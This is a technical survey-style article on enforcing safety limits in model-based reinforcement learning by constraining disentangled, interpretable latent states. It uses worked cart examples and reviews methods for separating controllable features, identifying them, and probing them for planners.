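# Planning with latent state constraints: enforcing safety limits through disentangled, interpretable representations in model-based reinforcement learning

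## Planning in a learned model, and where a safety limit enters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can compare several plans before acting. If the agent receives camera images, it often represents each one as a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and makes its predictions in that form.

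Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, suggested that the list of numbers could also be used to enforce safety limits. If one number tracked a quantity that people recognise, such as the robot's position, a person could set a limit on that number, and the agent could reject every plan that it predicts will break the limit. Such a limit is a latent state constraint. They made the suggestion in one sentence on future work and did not test it, so most of the evidence that bears on it comes from other people's work on planning, safe reinforcement learning and what learned representations contain.

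### States, actions and the world model

The agent's problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The state must contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

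For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is its position p and speed v, and its action is an acceleration a between −2 and +1 m/s². Each time step lasts 0.5 s and adds first 0.5 × v to the position, then 0.5 × a to the speed. The cart starts at p = 1.2 m with v = 1.0 m/s, and p may be at most 2.0 m. After one step the cart is at 1.7 m whatever action it takes, because the acceleration changes only its speed during that step. If it coasts (a = 0) in the first step, it reaches 2.2 m in the second and breaks the limit. If it brakes fully (a = −2), its speed drops to zero and it can stay at 1.7 m.

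An agent with a camera receives neither p nor v, only pictures. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each picture o into a latent state z, and a second network, the predictor, takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state:

z₁ = enc(o₁), ẑ₂ = pred(z₁, a₁), ẑ₃ = pred(ẑ₂, a₂), …

The hats mark predictions. The encoder and predictor together form a world model, and the sequence of predictions is called a rollout. The formulas follow *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), whose encoder turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 192 numbers. In tasks that involve moving objects around, its predictor uses the last three frames because a single frame does not show speed. Latent states can be much smaller. In one experiment with four fixed mazes, Kooi and colleagues reduced a 48 × 48 picture to three numbers, two that follow the agent's position and one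 that distinguishes the wall layouts.

The latent state is not guaranteed to be a state in the textbook sense. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a learned summary of what the agent has seen and done, which may be good enough for one question but not for another. For example, two histories can look the same for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

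### Choosing a plan by sampling

Many planners that use a world model guess action sequences and then refine them, usually with the cross-entropy method. In the settings used by Maes and colleagues, the planner draws 300 random action sequences, each five steps long, and computes a rollout for each. It scores a sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distance and draws 300 new ones from a distribution with the same mean and spread as those 30. After 10 to 30 rounds, depending on the task, the sequences cluster around a good plan, though not necessarily the best one, because the method can settle on a plan that is only better than similar plans.

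The agent then carries out the start of the plan, observes again and replans, a scheme called model predictive control. The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) executes only the first action of the best sequence. It also draws 300 sequences but keeps only the best 10, over 15 rounds. Replanning matters because each prediction in a rollout builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. Maes and colleagues execute all five steps before replanning, and each step bundles five actions, so the agent takes 25 actions without correcting its course. This is harmless in a block-pushing benchmark but would be questionable near a hard limit.

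This procedure does not account for safety unless someone adds it. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), which uses the same kind of planner, notes that only the latent distance determines the ranking. That distance counts only at the end of the rollout, so a cart that overshoots to 2.2 m and backs up to a goal at 1.9 m scores the same as one that creeps up to 1.9 m and stops, provided that both finish in the same state. A limit therefore fits naturally in the ranking step, where the planner already has the whole predicted path and can reject an action sequence because of any state along it.

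### A limit on the total, a limit at every step, and a penalty

Safe reinforcement learning has no single definition of a safety limit. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say the variety of definitions is part of why it is hard to get an overview of the field.

The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost C to each step and requires the expected discounted total to stay within a budget d:

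E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d.

Suppose the cart incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends beyond 2.0 m, with no discounting. A budget of d = 0.1 then permits one run in ten to overshoot for one step, or one run in a hundred to overshoot for ten steps. That may be a sensible rule for wear or energy use, but it is a poor one for collisions. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) also points out that the budget applies to an average over starting states, so the agent may meet it and still be unsafe from some of them.

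A state-wise limit requires Cₜ ≤ w at every step t of every run. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A single drop violates the limit, however well the robot behaves at other times. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) and *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) define a softer limit, which bounds the expected cost at each step. Under this definition, if the cart's motion is noisy, its expected position can be 2.0 m while half the runs end up past that mark. When costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, a limit on the total cost also rules out a violation at any step.

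In Kooi and colleagues' sentence, latent state constraints appear to be state-wise, meaning that every latent state in the plan has to satisfy the condition.

Subtracting a fixed penalty per metre from the reward, with the planner unchanged, cannot single out 2.0 m, the best position that the limit allows. Suppose the cart earns one point per metre of its position after two steps, and the designer subtracts c points per metre. The score is then (1 − c) times the position. If c is below 1, the best plan is full acceleration, which ends at 2.45 m. If c is above 1, the best plan is full braking, which ends at 1.7 m. If c is exactly 1, all plans tie.

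Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no penalty weight makes the right answer optimal, even as one of several tied solutions. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but for every c ≥ 0 the weighted sum cos x + c sin x reaches its minimum only at an end of the range. Penalties can also fail to reproduce a limit on totals. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. Choosing between the permitted moves by coin flip solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do this.

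A large enough penalty can enforce a state-wise limit. If the designer penalises only the overshoot beyond 2.0 m, any c above 1 makes the cart stop exactly at the limit. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result for deterministic systems: under mild assumptions, some finite penalty on entering a failure state is enough to make the optimal behaviour safe wherever safety is possible, and in theory larger penalties do no harm. But the right size is hard to choose. If the cart earns two points per metre instead of one, an overshoot penalty of 1.5, which worked before, lets it run to 2.45 m. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that one often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and according to *CSPO* (2026), large coefficients can make training updates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

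Ramirez and colleagues also argue that setting an explicit limit helps with accountability, which seems more important here than the mathematics. A limit such as "at most 2.0 m" is in the units of the quantity it limits, and anyone can check whether the agent kept to it. People can also see when it has been relaxed, whereas lowering a coefficient from 1.5 to 0.9 looks like routine tuning. But a planner can only apply a limit in metres if something in its latent state corresponds to metres.

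### Disentangled and interpretable

A representation is disentangled when each of its features (a number in the latent state, or a small group of them) varies with only one underlying factor of the environment. It is interpretable when people can understand it, which *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) takes to mean that a person should be able to predict how a change in the world would alter the representation, and vice versa. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) counts interpretability as part of disentanglement. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat the two as distinct properties and show that disentanglement does not guarantee interpretability.

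Applied to the cart, their argument is that a feature might depend on position alone but scramble its order, so that 1.9 m, 2.0 m and 2.1 m receive three unrelated values. The feature is perfectly separated from speed, but no threshold on it expresses "at most 2.0 m". Marconato and colleagues therefore also require that the feature steadily rise or fall with its factor. Separation can also fail to help when the factor itself is unfamiliar. The 2016 work describes a hypothetical model of share prices in which one well-separated feature combines public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about interest rates.

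Features can also be interpretable without being disentangled. For example, p and p + 0.5v give the cart's position now and one step later. Both are in metres and easy to understand, but the second mixes position with speed.

A quantity may also be recoverable from a latent state that has no separate feature for it. Maes and colleagues trained linear probes, small models that estimate a known quantity from all 192 numbers in the latent state. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the probes' estimates correlated with the true values at 0.974 for the agent's location and 0.986 for the block's, although the training objective doesn't tie location to any particular one of the 192 numbers. This weakens the case for the separated features in the 2022 proposal, because a planner could in principle apply its limit to the probe's output instead.

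### The 2022 proposal and what it needs

Kooi and colleagues trained an encoder to separate the features that the agent's actions change from those they don't. In randomly generated mazes, the encoder represented the first group as two numbers that track the agent's position, and the second as a 6 × 6 grid of numbers that describes the walls. They then ran a planner that looked three steps ahead, predicting only the two position numbers and holding the walls fixed. The agent earned more reward with this planner than it did using the same representation without planning. The experiment had no forbidden region and did not count violations. They raise the safety idea afterwards, writing that such a representation "could allow incorporating latent state constraints in a planning algorithm".

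One can impose limits on latent states without any of this. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, train a failure classifier, a function that labels a latent state safe or unsafe on the strength of labelled examples. It needs no feature with a name. What a person loses is the ability to read the limit, or to change 2.0 m to 1.8 m without collecting new labels. That is the advantage the proposal offers, and it holds only if five things are true together:

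1. The feature is separate. If the room's brightness leaks into the position feature, one and the same threshold may stop the cart at 2.0 m by day and at 2.3 m in the evening.

2. It is the right quantity. Someone has to establish which feature is position and which way it runs. Kooi and colleagues report that this changes with the random seed of the training run: the first two features might be +x and +y in one run and −y and +x in the next. The quantity may also be missing. Kim and colleagues study a robot that must not overheat a pan, and an ordinary colour camera shows the pan's temperature poorly.

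3. The limit is on that feature, in that feature's own scale. If training happened to produce the feature 1 − 0.5p, then "p at most 2.0 m" becomes "feature at least 0", and the planner must check it at every state of the rollout.

4. The prediction is accurate. The planner checks predicted states, while the violation happens in the real world. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner which reports no violations inside its model may still be unsafe, and that a search for the best-scoring plan can favour the very actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

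5. A safe action remains. Once the cart has coasted to 1.7 m at 1.0 m/s, it has broken no limit, but it will be at 2.2 m on the next step however hard it brakes. Massiani and colleagues define the safe states accordingly, as those from which some behaviour avoids failure for all time, and a planner that only asks whether p is below 2.0 m now will not notice when it leaves them.

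## Training a representation to separate its features

A world model can predict well even if its features mix the cart's position with other quantities. Suppose one encoder outputs position p and velocity v, and another outputs p + v and p − v. A predictor or decoder can undo the mixing, so both encoders can reach the same training error, and that error gives no reason to prefer the one with a separate position feature. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) makes this point about every reversible transformation of the features. It proposes that the agent get extra information by acting and observing which features change.

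### Features that the agent can change one at a time

The 2017 method trains several features together with an equal number of policies, one for each feature. Policy k earns a reward, called selectivity, for changing feature k and leaving the others alone:

selectivity of k = expected value of |change in feature k| ÷ (sum of |changes| over all features).

If a move to the right changes the horizontal feature by 0.6 and the vertical one by 0.2, the horizontal feature's selectivity is 0.75. Selectivity reaches 1 only when no other feature changes. A reconstruction loss, which penalises errors in redrawing the picture from the features, helps keep the features informative.

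In the simplest test, the agent moved a small square around a 12 × 12 picture. Two of the four learned features followed the square's horizontal position, and the other two followed its vertical position. An encoder trained on reconstruction alone reproduced the picture properly but had no such features. The method also recovered the coordinates of two handwritten digits that the agent could move separately. According to the paper, the method finds only what the agent directly controls, so it cannot account for other agents or things that move by themselves. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to changes that take three actions. Training was unstable and often produced fewer kinds of change than the environment allowed.

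Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, returned to the idea with a different objective. They compare the result of an action a with the result of a special action a₀ that does nothing:

log [T(x′ | x, a) ÷ T(x′ | x, a₀)],

where T is the probability of the next picture x′ given the current picture x. Any factor that the action leaves alone contributes equally to the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels out. What remains depends only on the factor that the action changed, and the method trains classifiers to estimate it.

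The hardest test was DoorKey, a grid game with a key and a locked door. On average, a learned feature accounted for 57% of the variation in its own factor (ideally 100%) and 25% of the variation in the other factor it predicted best (ideally 0%). The method did not recover the door's vertical coordinate, which the agent cannot change but needs to know.

The cart also poses a problem, because its position after one step is the same whether it brakes or coasts. Comparing an action with doing nothing over one step therefore gives no information about how the action affects position, which is the variable that has the limit. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant variables can't be controlled in one step, or at all.

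### Four losses for two partitions

Kooi and colleagues built on the method in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues, 2018), which trains an encoder together with a network that predicts how each action changes the latent state. In the game Catcher, where a paddle must catch a falling ball, the encoder reduced the picture to three numbers but did not separate the features the agent can control from those it cannot.

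An optional loss lets a person choose the direction in which each action should move the latent state. In Catcher, the chosen directions were (1, 1) for one action and (−1, 1) for the other. This made the first feature rise or fall with the action and the second rise whatever the agent did, so a person had in effect specified by hand which feature the agent could control.

The 2022 method trains an encoder to split its output into two partitions, z = (zᶜ, zᵘ), for controllable and uncontrollable features. Four losses determine what goes into each.

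**Predicting the controllable part.** One network predicts the next zᶜ from the current latent state and the action:

L_c = ‖pred_c(zᶜₜ, sg(zᵘₜ), aₜ) − zᶜₜ₊₁‖².

The model that predicts the agent's movement needs zᵘ as an input because a wall can block a move. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats zᵘ as a fixed input when it adjusts the encoder to reduce L_c. Without the stop, training to reduce L_c would also change zᵘ to encode whatever helps predict the agent's movement, which could include the agent's position.

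**Predicting the uncontrollable part.** A second network predicts the next zᵘ without seeing the action:

L_u = ‖pred_u(zᵘₜ) − zᵘₜ₊₁‖².

If zᵘ contained the agent's position, this network could not predict which way the agent was about to move, and the error would stay high. Training therefore favours an encoder that keeps position out of zᵘ. Only L_u ties zᵘ to the features that evolve regardless of the action. This depends on varied training data, however. If the cart always brakes at 1.7 m in that data, its movement is predictable without the action, and L_u does much less to keep its position out of zᵘ.

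**Keeping latent states apart.** Both prediction losses have a useless perfect solution, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every picture. Kooi and colleagues prevent this collapse with a contrastive loss taken from François-Lavet and colleagues:

L_H = exp(−C‖z₁ − z₂‖),

where z₁ and z₂ are the latent states of two different pictures and C is a constant, which the earlier work set to 5. The loss is 1 if the two latent states coincide and below 0.01 if they are a distance of 1 apart. It matters especially for walls. Within one maze the walls never move, so a constant zᵘ predicts them perfectly, and only the comparison between mazes gives the encoder a reason to record the layout.

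**Removing zᵘ from zᶜ.** The first three losses do not stop wall information from entering zᶜ. Walls are easy to predict, so they add little to L_c, and they make latent states from different mazes easier to tell apart, which lowers L_H. Kooi and colleagues therefore train an adversary, a network that estimates zᵘ from zᶜ:

L_adv = ‖adv(zᶜₜ) − zᵘₜ‖².

Training adjusts the adversary to reduce this error and the encoder to increase it. Without this loss, the encoder could give the same position different values in different mazes, so a threshold on the position feature would stop the agent at a different place in each maze.

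The features cannot be completely independent here, because an agent's position implies at least that its square is not a wall. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a taxi game, where a passenger can move only when the taxi does.

### What each partition held

In the four fixed mazes, the two position numbers made up zᶜ and the layout number was zᵘ. In Catcher, zᶜ tracked the paddle and zᵘ tracked the ball. Catcher is a more demanding test of the second predictor than the mazes because the ball moves by itself.

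The third experiment, in which zᵘ was the 6 × 6 grid of wall features, drew from more than 25 million possible mazes, so the encoder could not memorise the layouts. Kooi and colleagues compared the method with inverse prediction, which trains an encoder so that another network can infer the action from two successive latent states. This objective encourages the encoder to represent the agent's position, because a change of position reveals the action, but does less to encourage it to represent walls that the agent never touches.

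Another comparison was with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each action. It was trained end to end, so the same reward signal also shaped the encoder. Neither objective includes a loss for predicting the next latent state, a prediction that a planner needs.

The planner also came from François-Lavet and colleagues. It starts from the current latent state, tries the actions with the highest estimated values, predicts the resulting states and repeats the process to a chosen depth. It scores each branch by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the final state. In the earlier work, planning to depths of 1, 3 and 6 helped agents learn from a limited set of random moves in varied mazes. The model in that work had to predict all 192 numbers in the latent state, whereas Kooi and colleagues' three-step planner had to predict only 2 of 38 because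 it held zᵘ fixed.

These results show that the separation can work, but not how often it would work for someone who did not already know what the features should look like. Kooi and colleagues chose hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, by inspecting the latent features by hand, so the published plots come from settings selected partly because their features looked interpretable. Manual inspection is practical when zᶜ has two numbers that should form a map of a maze, but it would be much harder with a hundred features. A person also had to choose the size of each partition, and the environments were small and simple.

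### Fixed walls and moving hazards

Holding zᵘ constant is correct for walls, but in Catcher the planner would wrongly treat the ball as staying in the air, and near people this error could be dangerous.

Suppose a person starts at 4.0 m on the cart's track and walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, and the cart must stay at least 1 m away. After three time steps of 0.5 s, the person is at 2.5 m, so the cart may go no further than 1.5 m. A planner that holds zᵘ fixed would still place the person at 4.0 m and allow the cart to go to 3.0 m.

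The planner can fix this by applying the trained state-only predictor repeatedly, so that each predicted zᶜ is paired with the zᵘ for the same moment. This takes little compute because the predictor does not use the agent's actions as input. A planner that compares 300 action sequences can compute one future for zᵘ and use it for all of them.

*Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) took a similar approach in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its world model has one branch for what the actions control and another for what they do not, such as the movement of other vehicles. The model first predicts several future states of the second branch, and the driving policy then takes them into account. Total reward was clearly lower when the policy received only the current state of that branch. Because the reward combined progress along the road with penalties for collisions and steering, the result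 does not show how many collisions the forecasts prevented.

The person example also shows that a limit may need both partitions. The gap between the cart and the person is a feature of zᵘ minus a feature of zᶜ, which makes sense only if both features are in the same units, and none of the four losses ensures that they are. The separation is even less clean in CARLA because the camera moves with the car, so steering changes where every other vehicle appears in the picture. Pan and colleagues therefore treat the other vehicles as partly controllable.

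If the person steps back when the cart approaches, the future of zᵘ depends on the plan, so one shared forecast is no longer enough. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023), which extends Iso-Dream, lets the controllable part occasionally influence the uncontrollable part.

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, make the opposite simplification by predicting controllable and uncontrollable features independently. Their model builds on LeWorldModel and uses 128 numbers for the controllable features and 64 for the uncontrollable ones. They note that it would need to be extended to handle a person working next to a robot. It would also have trouble with Kooi and colleagues' random mazes, because a predictor given only zᶜ cannot tell whether a wall blocks the next move unless information about the walls has leaked into zᶜ.

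The split made planning more robust to irrelevant movement. Byrd and colleagues trained each model on pictures with two moving rectangles added at the edges. On a task with a thin two-jointed arm, their planner, which uses only zᶜ, succeeded in 48% of trials, against 7% for LeWorldModel. Without the rectangles, LeWorldModel was better, at 86% against 61%.

Another of their results is more worrying for safety. On the block-pushing task, their model did better when trained with the rectangles (87%) than without them (78%). They suggest that one of the losses forces both partitions to carry information, so some of the useful information ends up in zᵘ when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable. Their probes support this, since the block's position and angle were easier to read from zᶜ in the model trained with rectangles. A planner that ignores zᵘ could therefore lose a quantity it needs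 for a limit, even one the agent controls.

### Relevance to reward as a second criterion

Dividing features by controllability puts an approaching person and a flickering screen in the same group, because the agent controls neither. Several methods therefore also divide features by whether they affect the reward, which gives four groups. Denoised MDP, an earlier method, counts only the controllable, reward-related group as useful, according to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024). Keeping only that group would discard another vehicle, which the agent doesn't control, even if a collision with it lowered the reward.

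Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, keep all four groups. They start from a pretrained world model with 350 million parameters, whose encoder turns each picture into 4,096 numbers. They leave that encoder unchanged and train four small networks to re-encode its output into groups of 1,024 numbers each. Only the networks for the two controllable groups receive the previous action, and a reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. The training loss is

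L = reconstruction error + 0.1 × reward prediction error,

where the reconstruction error measures how well the four groups together reproduce the original 4,096 numbers. They then fine-tune the pretrained dynamics model, the part that predicts the next latent state, on the regrouped numbers.

To test the result, they planned with the cross-entropy method, looking 32 steps ahead and choosing the action sequence with the largest predicted total reward. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an expert.

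| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 variants with a new background, object or maze layout | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Extra training does not seem to explain the gain on the familiar tasks. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but no regrouping scored 0.167, though over half as many runs per task. CausalDreamer did better on six of the ten familiar tasks and worse on four. Among the variants, it did better when the background or object changed and worse on all three new maze layouts. Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests, and a score of 0.199 is far from expert performance, so this is modest evidence that the grouping helps with planning.

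"Planning with latent state constraints" tested the separation by replaying the same episodes with two different backgrounds. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent state fell in the groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original encoder's output. About a quarter of the change still reached the reward-relevant groups. The paper did not test whether things that affect the reward stay out of the other groups, or whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

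The separation is weaker during planning than the design suggests. The dynamics model kept its original architecture, so the action can influence its predictions for all four groups, and its reward predictor takes all four as input. A group of 1,024 numbers is also not a single feature that a person could set a limit on.

For safety, the larger difficulty is the use of relevance to reward as the criterion. A feature that is irrelevant to reward can matter a great deal, particularly when the designer has deliberately stated the safety requirement as a separate limit. If the cart earns reward only for reaching its goal, a person beside the track has no effect on the reward, so the method, working as intended, would group that person with the wallpaper. According to Jha and colleagues, the theory behind another method, IFactor, shows that learning a good policy requires all reward-relevant variables,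 including uncontrollable ones. That result corrects Denoised MDP's omission of the uncontrollable ones, but it does not ensure that the representation keeps variables that matter only to a limit.

Adding a collision penalty would make the person relevant to the reward, but if the training data contain no collisions or near misses, a reward predictor can be accurate without representing people at all. CausalDreamer keeps the information about people because its four groups must jointly reproduce the original latent state, but a planner that used only the reward-relevant groups could miss it.

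A natural change would be to train a second predictor for the safety cost and keep every feature that either predictor needs. This would require examples in which the cost varies, or labels for the quantity that the safety limit restricts.

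## Matching features to real quantities and naming them

Even perfectly separated features are unnamed numbers. After training, a person can compare the features with measured positions to find which one follows the cart's position and on what scale. Alternatively, they can supply labels or rules during training that fix what a feature means.

The amount of work depends on identifiability, which is the question of whether the training data and objective determine the true factors, and how much they leave open. For a cart with position p and speed v, the possibilities include these:

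| What training leaves open | Example of a learned feature | What a person needs to apply "p at most 2.0 m" |
|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | −p, somewhere in the list | Enough labelled pictures to find the feature and its direction |
| Scale and offset | 1 − 0.5p | Labels at two different positions |
| A steadily rising curve | p³ | A label at 2.0 m, and another for each new limit |
| Rotation | (p + v)/√2 | Enough labels to work out how to combine several features |
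| Any reversible mixing | A curved function of p and v | Enough labels to fit a curved function of several features |

### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled pictures alone cannot identify the factors that generated them. If there are two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to replace them with new factors that each depend on all the old ones, without changing the distribution of the factors or of the pictures.

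For example, if the cart's rescaled position p and speed v are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the same is true of (p + v)/√2 and (p − v)/√2. Both pairs explain the pictures equally well. The proof does not rule out learning separated features, but a method needs something else to succeed, such as a built-in assumption or extra information about the pictures.

One source of extra information is intervention, which means setting a factor from outside, for example by picking up the cart and putting it down elsewhere. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) learns from sequences of pictures and a record of which factors were the targets of an intervention at each step, but not of the factors' values. If interventions on position do not always coincide with interventions on other factors, the method can, under its assumptions, isolate the part of the latent state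 that depends on position. It assigns each part of the latent state to a target, so the position feature can be named from the record, but its units remain unknown and it could still be p³.

A later method from the same group, *BISCUIT* (2023), does not need the record. It assumes instead that the agent's effect on each factor is either on or off, as when a robot arm touches an object or does not. A person then has to work out which real quantity each recovered factor represents.

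An agent's own actions are a kind of intervention, but they may not directly target the quantity that the safety limit restricts. The cart's actions affect its position only with a delay, so a record of their targets would list the speed feature, while the limit is on position.

### Recovering the factors up to a rotation

The most precise recent result concerns LeJEPA, a training objective with two parts. The first makes the latent states of related images, such as successive video frames, similar. The second prevents collapse by keeping the overall distribution of latent states close to a Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. LeWorldModel extends this objective to agents.

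Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world whose true factors z are independent and Gaussian and change from one picture to the next by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive states are. They prove that any encoder that minimises the LeJEPA loss in this world produces the latent state h = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

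The proof splits each latent feature into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the feature's variance, the correlation between its successive values is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + ….

Because ρ is below 1, this sum is largest when the feature is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Minimising the first part of the loss maximises these correlations, which removes the nonlinear parts. The second part forces the features to be uncorrelated and equally spread out, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

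Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the factors are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each step adds independent noise, then only Gaussian factors guarantee that every best encoder is linear.

A rotation does not harm a planner that scores plans by their distance from a goal image, because the encoder rotates the predicted state and the goal in the same way, which preserves the distance between them. Klindt and colleagues prove more generally that planning with h gives the same actions and the same cost as planning with z if rotation does not change the cost.

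Rotation changes a limit on one coordinate. Suppose a person mistakes the first feature for position p when it is (p + v)/√2, where v is velocity, and sets a limit of 2.0 on it. To keep the numbers simple, p is in metres and v in metres per second, without rescaling.

| State of the cart | Value of the feature | Limit on the feature | Limit on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2.2, v = 0 | 1.56 | Accepts | Refuses |
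| p = 1.2, v = 2.0 | 2.26 | Refuses | Accepts |

The first error is more dangerous. A cart moving slowly enough could get to almost 2.83 m before the feature reached 2.0. The refusal in the second row is prudent only by luck, because at that speed the cart will be at 2.2 m one step later. Another training run could just as well produce the feature (p − v)/√2, which is only 1.41 when the cart is at 3.0 m and still moving forward at 1 m/s.

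### Reading position with a labelled probe

A linear probe can undo the rotation. If the two features are h₁ = (p + v)/√2 and h₂ = (p − v)/√2, then

p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,

and the planner should check that 0.707h₁ + 0.707h₂ is at most 2.0. In the first row of the table, both features are 1.56, so the probe gives 2.2 m and the planner refuses. In the second row, they are 2.26 and −0.57, so the probe gives 1.2 m and the planner accepts.

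A person can fit a linear probe without knowing the rotation in advance. They measure the cart's position in some training pictures, then find the weights w and offset b that minimise the squared error between w·h + b and the measured positions. If the relationship is exactly linear and the measurements are perfect, two features require three suitably varied pictures and 192 features require 193, but real data need more. Once the probe is fitted, changing the limit requires no new labels.

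Separated features could still reduce the number of labels needed. They could also prevent a probe from relying on irrelevant features, such as brightness, that happened to vary with position in the labelled pictures.

The repair works only if the latent state is close to a linear function of the true factors, which depends on the training data. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on pictures of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, linear probes explained up to 95% of the variation in the angles. They then used the same simulated camera to record 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm, and trained encoders on those pictures. With pairs of pictures one frame apart, a linear probe explained 71% of the variation in the first joint's angle and none in the second's. With pairs eight frames apart, the probe explained 80% and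 78%.

The agent's movements broke several of the theorem's assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles wrapped around. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk. That is easy in a simulator, but a real robot that moves randomly may exceed the safety limit while collecting the data.

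Maes and colleagues' probes were more accurate in the block-pushing task, possibly because they had 192 numbers to combine, while the Reacher encoder had only two.

The cart breaks an assumption too, because its next position depends on its speed, while the theorem requires each factor to change independently of the others. For encoders that fall short of the optimum in a Gaussian world, Klindt and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared distance between h and the nearest rotation of z:

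D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Here δ measures how far the first part of the loss is from its minimum, and ε measures how far the features are from being uncorrelated and equally spread out. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11. But even if the average error is small, the error can be large in the few states close to a limit.

### Reading predicted states

The planner applies the limit to predicted latent states, so a probe that works on real pictures is not enough. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, include this in their definition of physical interpretability. They require a mapping ν from latent states to physical states such that

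ν(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(ν(z)),

where dyn is the model's prediction and dyn_phys is the real physics. For the cart, predicting the next latent state and then reading the position must give the same answer as reading the current position and speed and then applying the laws of motion.

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) tested this in Two Rooms, a grid game in which the agent steps on a button to open a door and then walks to a goal while avoiding lava. They trained a version of LeWorldModel with a separate set of latent features for each square, and fitted a linear probe to detect which objects were where. They scored the probe by F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and equals 1 when there are none.

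| Training trajectories | F1 for agent and door, real pictures | F1 after 10 predicted steps | F1 after 40 predicted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Checking the probe only on real pictures would have revealed no errors in either case. Static objects such as walls and lava remained easy to detect. The errors were in the positions of the agent and the door, and a limit would most often restrict the agent's position.

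### Building physical quantities into the world model

Another approach is to reserve part of the latent state for named quantities during training. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) does this for three simulated systems. In Cart Pole, a cart balances a pole, and the four quantities are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Lunar Lander is a spacecraft with six quantities. Donkey Car is a small racing car, and its quantities are its two position coordinates, heading and speed.

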